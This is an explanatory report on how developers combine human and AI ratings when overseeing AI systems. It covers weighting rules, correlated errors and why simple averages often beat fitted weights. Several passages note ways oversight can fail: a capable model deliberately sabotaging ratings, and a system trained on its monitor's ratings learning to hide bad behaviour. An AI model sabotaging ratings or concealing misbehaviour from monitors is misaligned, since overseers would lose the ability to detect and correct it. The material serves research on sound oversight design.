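# When to weight, average or route human and AI ratings in AI oversight

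## How human and AI ratings are used to oversee AI systems

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces and acting on the result, whether by correcting the system, comparing it with a rival or shutting it off. Much of this checking is done through ratings. An oversight rating is a verdict on a particular output, such as that an answer is accurate, a plan is unsafe or one reply is better than another. Both people and other AI models give these ratings. When a developer collects both kinds, the two will sometimes conflict, and the developer needs a rule for turning them into one verdict.

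Suppose a rater has to judge whether this sentence from a chatbot's longer answer is accurate: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." It is inaccurate, because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, but a hurried reader could easily miss the error. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people do this kind of task, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Each sentence also had a trusted label, "accurate" or "inaccurate", so the researchers could score every rater against it. An item with a trusted reference answer like this is an audited item.

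### What developers do with the ratings

One use of these ratings is to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, describes this method and a variant in which AI provides some of the feedback. If raters keep approving sentences like the one about Curie, training rewards plausible falsehoods.

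Developers also use ratings for evaluation, adding them up to find, for example, that 900 of 1,000 sentences are accurate. Individual mistakes matter less here than a bias in one direction. A rater who wrongly passes 30 sentences and wrongly fails 30 others doesn't change the score, but one who wrongly passes 60 and wrongly fails none inflates it by six percentage points.

In monitoring, raters check a system's outputs while it is in use, and high average accuracy doesn't make up for a problem they miss. Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a monitor that needs few resources checks everything and sends the most suspicious or unclear cases to one that needs more. They also warn against training a system on its monitor's ratings, even if those ratings work well for monitoring, because the system may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

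### Human raters, committees and AI raters

A human rater is usually a paid participant who works through items one at a time. Because individuals make mistakes, developers often give the same item to several people and use the most common answer. This report calls such a group a committee, even if its members never meet. Combining ratings this way can improve accuracy considerably. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters matched the trusted label 75.1% of the time, while the majority answer of about five or six raters matched it 80.6% of the time.

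An AI rater is a language model instructed to judge an output, sometimes with the help of a search engine. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so researchers sample it repeatedly and keep the most common answer. Jain and colleagues drew 50 samples per sentence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, drew 20 from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The share of samples that agree can also serve as a measure of the model's confidence. From here on, "judge" means a human rater, a committee or an AI rater, and all the samples from one model count as one judge.

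The most obvious reason to use AI raters is cost. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that expert human ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while AI ratings are fast and cheap. AI raters are also often more accurate. On the tasks that Xu and colleagues assembled, which ranged from reading comprehension to detecting deception, GPT-5-mini was roughly 19 percentage points more accurate than untrained humans.

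One reason to keep human raters is that an AI rater may share blind spots with the system it checks or be fooled by deceptive outputs, as Xu and colleagues point out. They add that judgments about what people want need some grounding in what people say. Jain and colleagues note that a capable model might also deliberately sabotage the ratings. Even if every judge is honest, human ratings are useful because humans and AI fail on different items. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, which the paper calls the opportunity, and only the AI was right on 15.5%, which it calls the risk. A hypothetical oracle that picked a correct judge whenever there was one would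 have been right on 78.0%.

### Bias, random error and shared error

Bias is error that consistently goes in the same direction. Shah and colleagues suggest that human raters may favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental health chatbot, lists two biases that earlier work had documented in AI raters: the order in which answers appear can affect which one a model chooses, and models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

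Random error, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. A tired rater might misread "1911" in the afternoon but read it correctly in the morning. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error but not bias, so a consistent rater can still be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small AI raters whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Sampling a model 50 times instead of five makes its verdict more stable, but if the model has Curie's prizes the wrong way round, all 50 samples may well contain the same mistake.

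Error correlation is the degree to which two judges err on the same items and in the same direction. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of items. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure becomes 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. They then agree on a wrong answer more than five times as often, although neither judge is less accurate.

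Correlations of this size do occur. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three different companies, each 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. A standard formula turns such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, it is

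n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families, whose average correlation was 0.391 on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The result was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. The formula describes how much noise averaging removes and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, but the votes also showed that the models' errors were correlated. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

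Current evidence suggests that adding a human brings in more new information than adding another model. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between humans and AI, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Kohli likewise estimated that human panels contain about twice as many effective votes as panels of models. That estimate probably overstates the humans' advantage, because Kohli's reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. Pooled human labels can also bias results in the AI's favour. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that where human raters disagree, scoring against their pooled label often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass them. Every figure for accuracy or error correlation depends on how good the reference answers are.

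### Three ways to settle one disagreement

In a hypothetical example using the Curie sentence, two of three human raters mark it accurate, so the committee's verdict is "accurate" and its score is 2/3, or 0.67. The AI rater gives "accurate" in 7 of 20 samples, so its verdict is "inaccurate" and its score is 0.35. The developer will accept the sentence if the combined score exceeds 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined verdict |
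|---|---|---|
| Pooling: equal weight for each judge | (0.67 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.51 | Accurate |
| Weighting: 1/4 to the humans, 3/4 to the AI | 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.43 | Inaccurate |
| Routing: use the AI if at least 75% of its samples agree, otherwise the humans | 65% agree, so the humans decide | Accurate |

Weighting happens to get this sentence right. If the sentence had been true, weighting would have been the only rule to fail on the same numbers, so a single case cannot show which rule is best. Weighting and routing are fitted rules, meaning that the developer chooses their weights or thresholds to suit past results, normally the judges' record on audited items. Here the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the routing threshold is 75%. If the threshold were lowered to 60%, the AI would decide.

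An equal average is a simple rule because it needs no past results. Using one judge throughout needs none either, provided there is no real doubt about which judge is better. Even a simple rule involves some choices. If the developer pooled all 23 votes instead of giving each judge an equal share, the 20 AI samples would outnumber the three humans and the sentence would fail by 14 votes to 9. If each judge supplied only a yes or a no, equal weighting would leave a tie.

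### Combining verdicts and giving advice

All three rules assume that the judges work separately and that a formula then combines their verdicts. A developer can instead show a human the AI's answer and let the human decide. Shah and colleagues call the first arrangement hybridisation and the second assistance. With assistance, the human does the weighting mentally, so nobody can set the weights directly.

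People do not weight advice especially well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's answer as new evidence even though it rests partly on information the person already had. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants erred in the other direction, giving the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and having people decide the rest without its help worked almost as well as any design in which people also saw its predictions.

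Advice can also remove the difference in errors that makes a second judge useful. When Shi and colleagues gave raters a list of candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees' accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap.

### Does combining help by default?

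The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. They therefore did not achieve complementarity on average, which requires a combination to outperform the better of its judges.

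Human-AI combinations outperformed the better party by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of experiments in the sample used AI systems that were 73% accurate on different tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

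In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The result is therefore mainly about advice, and it is weak evidence against combining independent verdicts by formula, which has a better record. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, who simulated groups of doctors and AI models on more than 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different errors.

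Later work on human-AI collaboration has mostly confirmed the 2024 finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier sample. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (effect size 0.53) and worse than the better of humans or AI alone (effect size 0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when humans and AI divided the work, but this finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments.

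Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-analysed the original 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Those conditions tended to have better results, especially when the AI also explained itself. But no study had varied the feedback experimentally, so the link remains tentative.

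Human ratings may add less as AI raters improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, and found that human judgment added real value. They estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best possible collaboration would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

A developer who wants to do better than the more accurate judge alone therefore has to choose how to combine the ratings, and the obvious way is to fit a rule to audited items. The best-fitting weights do at least as well as equal weights on the items used for fitting, because equal weights are among the options. They may do worse on new items if the audited sample was small, the judges have changed, or the system under oversight has learned what its judges let through. Forecasters know a version of this problem as the forecast combination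 puzzle, the finding that plain averages of forecasts often beat averages with carefully estimated weights. Yet a plain average gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one, even when the developer has ample evidence of which is which. The developer needs to know when a rule fitted to past accuracy beats one that isn't fitted.

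## What the optimal weight is and what one must know to compute it

The optimal weight is the one that minimises the combined rating's expected error. Computing it requires the judges' true error statistics, which nobody knows exactly. But the optimal weight shows the most that a developer could gain by fitting a weight, and its formula shows what they would have to measure.

The formula comes from forecasting. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, choosing the weights from each set's past errors. They reported in *The Combination of Forecasts* (reprinted in Ghysels, Swanson and Watson, 2010) that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

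### Two numerical ratings

Suppose a human and an AI each score an answer out of 10, and neither scores too high or too low on average. Let vH and vA be the variances of their errors, meaning the average squared distance between each judge's score and the trusted one. Let c be the covariance, the average of the human's error multiplied by the AI's. It is positive if the two judges tend to overrate the same answers and underrate the same answers. If the human's score gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the combined error has variance

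V(w) = w²vH + (1 − w)²vA + 2w(1 − w)c.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, so

2w·vH − 2(1 − w)vA + 2(1 − 2w)c = 0,

and solving for w gives the human's optimal weight:

w* = (vA − c) / (vH + vA − 2c).

If the errors are uncorrelated, c is zero and each judge's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance, so a judge with twice the variance gets half as much weight.

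*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the optimal weights for any number of judges as Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the matrix of the variances and covariances of the judges' errors and 1 is a column of ones. With the true Σ, the combination never has a higher error variance than the best single judge.

The two cases below show how much the optimal weight helps. In the first, the judges are similar, and in the second, the human's error variance is four times the AI's.

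| | Similar judges | Unequal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human variance, AI variance, covariance | 1.44, 1, 0.48 | 4, 1, 0.6 |
| Error correlation | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Human's optimal weight | 0.52 / 1.48 = 0.35 | 0.4 / 3.8 = 0.11 |
| Combined variance, optimal weight | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Combined variance, equal weights | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| Variance of the AI alone | 1 | 1 |

In each case some simple rule is already close to the optimum. For the similar judges it is the equal average, and for the unequal judges it is the AI alone. The reason is that the bottom of the curve is fairly flat. The formula for V(w) can be rearranged as

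V(w) = V(w*) + (vH + vA − 2c)(w − w*)²,

so halving the error in the weight cuts its cost to a quarter.

The wrong simple rule can still perform badly, as the 1.55 shows. An equal average beats the AI alone only if vH + 2c is less than 3vA. Near that boundary, neither simple rule does very well. If vH is 3, vA is 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, both rules give a variance of 1, while the optimal weight of 0.25 gives 0.75. Correlation shrinks this advantage. With vA still 1, an error correlation of 0.4 and no negative weights, the simple rules compare worst with the optimal weight when vH is about 1.9. Both then give a variance of 1, while the optimal weight gives 0.89.

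Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, likewise explains the gains from combining forecasts by the correlation between their errors and their relative error variances. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculates bounds on how much optimal weights can improve on an equal average. He reasons that if errors in estimating the weights are enough to make the equal average more accurate, the true optimal weights can't have offered a large improvement.

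### Negative weights and bias

The human's optimal weight is negative when c is larger than vA, which happens when the error correlation exceeds the AI's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) divided by the human's. For the unequal judges above, that ratio is 0.5. If their error correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.3, c would be 1.4 and the human's weight would be −0.4 / 2.2, or −0.18. If the AI then scored an answer 6 and the human scored it 8, the combined score would be about 5.6, lower than either score.

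Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why a negative weight on the human score can be right, even though it seems perverse. Both judges tend to err in the same direction, and the less reliable one, here the human, tends to err by more. A human score above the AI's therefore suggests that both are too high. At the boundary between positive and negative weights, where the weight is exactly zero, the human score adds nothing. This would happen if the rater copied the AI's score and added some random errors.

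Radchenko and colleagues also warn that weights in this region are unstable. If vH is 1.1 and vA is 1, raising c from 0.95 to 1.03 moves the human's weight from 0.25 to −0.75. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

When judges are biased, the developer wants to minimise the combined score's mean squared error, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the judges' average errors are bH and bA, the same formula works after replacing vH with vH + bH², vA with vA + bA², and c with c + bH·bA. For example, if the human in the similar pair scores answers one point too high on average, the human's weight falls from 0.35 to 0.21. If the AI also scores one point too low, the human's weight rises to 0.46, because the two biases then nearly cancel. If both judges score one point too high, the weight stays at 0.35 and the combined score is still one point too high, because weights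 that add up to one cannot remove a bias that both judges share. It is better to measure each judge's average error on audited items and subtract it before weighting.

### What disagreement does not reveal

Developers can estimate the formula's denominator, vH + vA − 2c, without reference answers, because it is the variance of the difference between the two scores and can be measured on any items that both judges have rated. They need audited items to estimate the numerator, vA − c, because the amount of disagreement doesn't show how much each judge contributes to it. If the similar judges swapped variances, they would disagree just as much, but the human's optimal weight would be 0.65 instead of 0.35.

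Shared error is even harder to detect. Suppose a popular misconception adds the same error to both judges' scores, raising vH, vA and c by 0.5 each. The disagreement between the judges and the optimal weight stay the same, but the combined variance rises by 0.5, and a developer without audited items would not know about the increase.

A developer can partly get around this for yes-or-no verdicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The developer can count those 6 shared errors without knowing which claim is true. The other 4 look just like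 agreement on the truth, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that the developer can't detect them from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions.

The number of quantities to estimate also grows quickly with the number of judges. Two judges have two variances and one covariance, while nine have nine variances and 36 covariances, before counting any biases. Bates and Granger also suggested a shortcut, ignoring the covariances. For the similar judges, this gives the human a weight of 0.41 and barely raises the variance. For the unequal judges, it gives the human a weight of 0.20 and produces a variance of 0.99, which removes most of the small gain over the AI alone.

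### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many oversight ratings are votes, not scores. Suppose that half of all sentences are accurate and that a judge is right with probability p, whether the sentence is accurate or not. A vote of "accurate" from this judge multiplies the odds that the sentence is accurate by p/(1 − p), and a vote of "inaccurate" divides them by the same amount. If the judges err independently, their multipliers combine by multiplication, so the logarithms add up. The optimal weight for each vote is therefore

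log(p / (1 − p)).

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual humans were right 75.1% of the time and the AI rater 87.7%. Using natural logarithms, a human vote gets a weight of 1.10 and the AI's vote gets 1.96. With one human and one AI, the AI's vote decides every disagreement, so the combination is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. Changing the weights doesn't help, because they matter only when the two disagree, and then the heavier vote decides. To do better, the developer needs either more voters or confidence scores, which would let a sure human overrule an unsure AI.

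In theory, adding a second human changes the result. Two humans who agree have a combined weight of 2.20, which is enough to outvote the AI. Setting ties aside, any weighted vote among three judges is equivalent either to a majority vote or to following one judge. Since no judge here outweighs the other two, the optimal rule is a simple majority vote, which would be right 89.2% of the time if all three judges erred independently.

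The rule for two judges has an exception when one answer is much more common. If 90% of sentences are accurate, the odds start at 9 to 1, which adds 2.20 in favour of "accurate" before anyone votes. The best rule is then to reject a sentence only if both judges reject it. If their errors are independent, this rule would be right 93.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 90% for accepting everything. So the developer has to know the base rate as well as each judge's accuracy. If a judge is more reliable on accurate sentences than on inaccurate ones, its two verdicts also need different weights.

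### Why five raters are worth less than five votes

All of these vote weights assume independence, and real committees don't come close to it. If five raters were each right with probability 0.751 and erred independently, the chance that at least three of them were right would be

10(0.751)³(0.249)² + 5(0.751)⁴(0.249) + (0.751)⁵ = 0.898,

or about 90%. The committees of Jain and colleagues reached only 80.6%. The comparison is rough, because committee sizes varied around an average of 5.5 ratings and the researchers scored ties as "inaccurate", but pooling the raters delivered only about a third of the improvement that independence would predict.

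Raters don't need to talk to each other for this to happen. Suppose each rater has an 87.5% chance of being right on 80% of the sentences, but only a 25% chance on the rest, which contain traps like the date of Curie's physics prize. The average rater is right 75% of the time. A majority of five is right on 98.4% of the ordinary sentences but only 10.4% of the traps, or 80.8% overall. This is close to the real figure, even though the imaginary raters decide separately. Their errors have a correlation of 0.33 because they find the same sentences hard. Adding more raters would make the majority wrong about the traps even more often.

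Humans and AI also find many of the same items hard. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the human committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21.7% (the committees' accuracy of 0.625 multiplied by Sonnet's error rate of 0.347).

Still, on seven of the eight datasets, human committees were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was, even though the committees were less accurate overall than either model. For yes-or-no ratings, how often a second judge is right when the first is wrong plays the role of the covariance term, so a developer can't choose the second judge by accuracy alone.

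### How much AI raters share their errors

The evidence that AI models share errors covers far more systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, using two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error if the official answer is wrong.

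These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how correlated their errors are. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always make the same mistake. Still, the percentages help explain why voting can fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

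Choosing models from different companies is only a limited remedy for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families on fixed claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

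If two judges are each wrong on 20% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36, they are both wrong on 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if one of the judges is wrong on 25% of false claims at that lower correlation, the figure rises to 9.5%.

Better weights also do little to improve a panel of similar judges. A majority vote of the nine models Kohli tested was 72.0% accurate on the main dataset, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in how much humans disagreed about the items explained only 6.8% of that gap, so the models seem to share difficulties beyond the ambiguity of the questions. Weighting each model by its accuracy on audited items raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2%. Weights that took error correlations into account, as those from the Bates and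 Granger formula do, closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

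## Why estimated weights often lose to simple averages

For half a century, forecasters have had the same problem that Kohli had with correlation-based weights. Estimated weights should approach the optimal ones as past results accumulate, yet an equal average often does better on new data. This forecast combination puzzle matters for oversight because a developer with a few dozen audited items has much the same shortage of data for estimating weights as a forecaster with a few dozen past quarters.

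### The record in forecasting

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named the puzzle. They forecast output growth using data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth, but combinations often beat it. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent performance.

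*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and found that in many of them the equal average came first or close to it. One contest in that review, the M-competition, applied many methods to 1,001 economic time series, and the equal average was the better of the two combination methods it included. Simple rules have stayed competitive since then. Wang and colleagues report that in the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination ranked third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts.

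In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested a range of weighting methods against the equal average, using the European Central Bank's regular survey of professional forecasters. Only a few methods beat the average for economic growth and unemployment, though more did for inflation. These successes may have been luck, because when researchers try many methods, the best will probably beat the average by chance. After correcting for this, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming the improvements would last.

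Estimated weights do sometimes beat equal ones. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) compared five procedures for estimating weights and found two that beat the equal average. In *Forecast Combinations in a DSGE-VAR Lab*, Costantini, Gunter and Kunst found that Bates and Granger's weights generally did better than equal ones on data simulated from a model of the economy.

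Psychologists found a similar pattern when they combined predictors instead of forecasts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described unit weights, which put every predictor on a common scale and count each one equally, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. Unit weights often predicted new cases about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better. The researcher still had to choose sensible predictors and get the signs right.

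The closest precedent for combining human and AI ratings comes from marketing. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting tasks. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and Blattberg and Hoch suggested weighting them equally as a practical rule. Models and managers tend to make different mistakes because a model applies the same formula every time, while a manager may know something that isn't in the database. But equal weighting also requires the two to be similarly accurate, and many human and AI raters are not.

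The forecasting record may overstate how well equal weights work, for a related reason. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that researchers usually screen out poor forecasts before combining the rest. The remaining forecasts are then about equally good, which is when an equal average works well. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since people have little reason to draw attention to the equal average when it does badly.

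### What it costs to estimate a weight

How much data a fitted weight needs can be worked out from the variances in the previous section. Suppose a human and an AI give numerical scores, and the developer has removed any bias. On each audited item the developer can calculate the human's error, eH, and the AI's error, eA. If the human's weight is w, the combined error is

eA − w(eA − eH).

Choosing the w that makes the squares of these errors as small as possible is a regression with a single slope, where the gap between the two errors predicts the AI's error. The variance of an estimated slope is roughly the leftover variance divided by n times the variance of the predictor, where n is the number of items. Here the leftover variance is V(w*), the error variance of the optimal combination. The variance of the predictor is vH + vA − 2c, or D for short. The estimated weight therefore has a variance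 of about

V(w*) / (nD).

A weight that misses the optimum by some amount raises the combined variance by D times the square of that amount. On average, then, estimation raises it by D × V(w*) / (nD), which is V(w*)/n. D cancels out, so the percentage cost is the same however much the judges disagree. With k judges there are k − 1 weights to estimate, because the last one follows from the others, and the cost becomes

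(k − 1)/n × V(w*).

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, use the same expression to compare estimated weights with an equal average. A fitted weight is worth having when this cost is smaller than what the simple rule loses by not being optimal. The break-even number of audited items is therefore

n = (k − 1) × V(w*) / (V(simple) − V(w*)),

where V(simple) is the error variance of the simple rule.

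For the pair of similar judges in the previous section, the better simple rule was the equal average, with a variance of 0.850 against an optimum of 0.817. The break-even point is 0.817 / 0.033, or about 25 audited items. For the unequal judges, the better simple rule was the AI alone, with a variance of 1 against an optimum of 0.958. The break-even point is 0.958 / 0.042, or about 23 items. The table gives the expected variance with an estimated weight.

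| Audited items | Similar judges | Unequal judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Best simple rule, no items needed | 0.85 (equal average) | 1.00 (AI alone) |

At the break-even point, the estimated weight is typically as far from the optimal weight as the simple rule is. For the similar judges, the human's optimal weight is 0.35, so an equal average is off by 0.15. With 25 audited items, the standard error of the estimated weight is also 0.15.

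The choice between an estimated weight and an equal average makes little difference on either side of that point. With 100 audited items, fitting a weight for the similar judges lowers the error variance by about 3% compared with an equal average. Picking the wrong simple rule can increase the error variance far more. For the unequal judges, an equal average has a variance of 1.55, and an estimated weight does better after only a handful of audited items.

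Estimating weights for two judges therefore takes few audited items if their error statistics don't change. Jain and colleagues had trusted labels for 1,918 sentences, far more than are needed to fit one weight.

### Why separate weights need many more items

The developer may want a different weight for each rater, topic or level of confidence, but each added weight requires more audited items. With two judges, 25 items keep the variance added by estimating the weights to 4% of the optimal variance. Giving 20 human raters their own weights alongside the AI means estimating 20 weights, which takes 500 items to meet the same standard, and the standard regression needs all 20 people to rate every item. Dividing items into ten topics with three confidence bands each creates 30 weights, even with only two judges, and takes 750 items.

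The extra weights may also help very little. Suppose the similar judges rate answers on ten equally common topics, and the human's optimal weight is 0.25 on half of the topics and 0.45 on the rest. Using 0.35 everywhere raises the variance by 1.48 × 0.1², or about 0.015. Ten separate weights avoid this increase, but estimating nine more weights adds 9 × 0.817/n to the variance. They therefore lower the variance overall only above about 500 audited items.

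Qian and colleagues draw a related distinction between matching the best single judge, when nobody knows in advance which one it is, and beating every judge by finding the best mixture. With K judges and n past results, the unavoidable added error is proportional to log(K)/n for the first goal and, when n is larger than K², to K log(1 + n/K)/n for the second. For ten judges and 200 results, these come to 0.012 and 0.15. The figures omit constants, so their exact ratio means little, but looking for the best mixture clearly requires much more data. That search is wasted if one judge already performs almost as well as the best mixture.

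### What the calculation assumes

The break-even numbers assume that the audited items are a random sample of the items the developer will later rate. An audit of only difficult cases gives a weight that may be wrong for other cases. The numbers also assume that the items are independent. A hundred sentences from ten chatbot answers contain less information than a hundred sentences from a hundred answers, because a rater who misunderstands an answer may misjudge several of its sentences.

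The calculation also assumes that the judges' error statistics stay the same. They often change, which is another explanation for the puzzle. Even when they don't, the formula slightly favors estimated weights in small samples. If the errors are normally distributed, n − k should replace n, which raises the two break-even points from 25 to 27 and from 23 to 25. Estimating and removing each judge's bias raises them a little more.

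Finally, the formula applies to squared errors in numerical scores, and votes behave differently. For the two humans and one AI in the previous section's voting example, the best rule was a simple majority vote, so estimating weights can't improve on it. Estimated weights usually produce the same verdicts as the majority vote, because small errors in the weights don't change any verdicts. But if the AI looks slightly too good in the audit, or the humans slightly too bad, the AI's weight will exceed the humans' combined weight and the AI will decide every verdict. With 50 audited items, this happens roughly a third of the time, and accuracy drops from 89.2% to 87.7%. With 1,000 items, it happens about 4% of the time.

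### Is error in the weights enough to explain the puzzle?

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) argue that simple averages often beat estimated weights because estimating weights from a limited sample introduces error. They support this with a small simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. The clearest case is when the optimal weights are equal, since the simple average is then exactly right and any estimated weight adds noise. Smith and Wallis describe the effect as "not large", but think it can still explain the puzzle because the advantage of the simple average is often tiny too.

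A later simulation in *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) used 30 observations to estimate the weight between two forecasts and repeated this a million times. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated weight produced a variance 3–4% higher than the equal average did. The formula V(w*)/n predicts an increase of 1/30, or 3.3%. When the forecasts differed in accuracy, the estimated weight sometimes produced a lower variance than the equal average, by up to about 15%.

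Claeskens and colleagues also show that estimated weights can bias a combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased. For two forecasts, the bias is the covariance between the estimated weight and the difference between the forecasts. For example, if the human's weight tends to be too high when the human's score is above the AI's, the combined score will be too high on average. If a developer fits the weight on one set of items and applies it to unrelated ones, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. Only the extra variance remains, which equals the added error from estimating the weight, derived above. The bias was negligible in the simulation anyway.

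Testing a fitted rule on the items used to fit it is a more common mistake. For the similar judges and 25 audited items, the fitted rule's combined variance would appear to be about 0.78, well below the equal average's 0.85. On new items, it would be 0.85, the same as the equal average's.

Smith and Wallis support Bates and Granger's suggested shortcut of ignoring the covariances, and Clemen's review had already found evidence for it in the forecasting competitions. As the previous section showed, when the judges' errors are strongly correlated, a slight change in the covariance can change the weight a lot. For two equally accurate judges with normally distributed errors and an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the weight estimated with the covariance is 1/(1 − ρ)² times that of the shortcut weight, which is four times as large at a correlation of 0.5.

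The simulation by Claeskens and colleagues supports this. When the forecasts were equally accurate, the shortcut was at most about 1% worse than the equal average, and usually much closer. When the forecasts differed most, it achieved nearly all of the 15% improvement.

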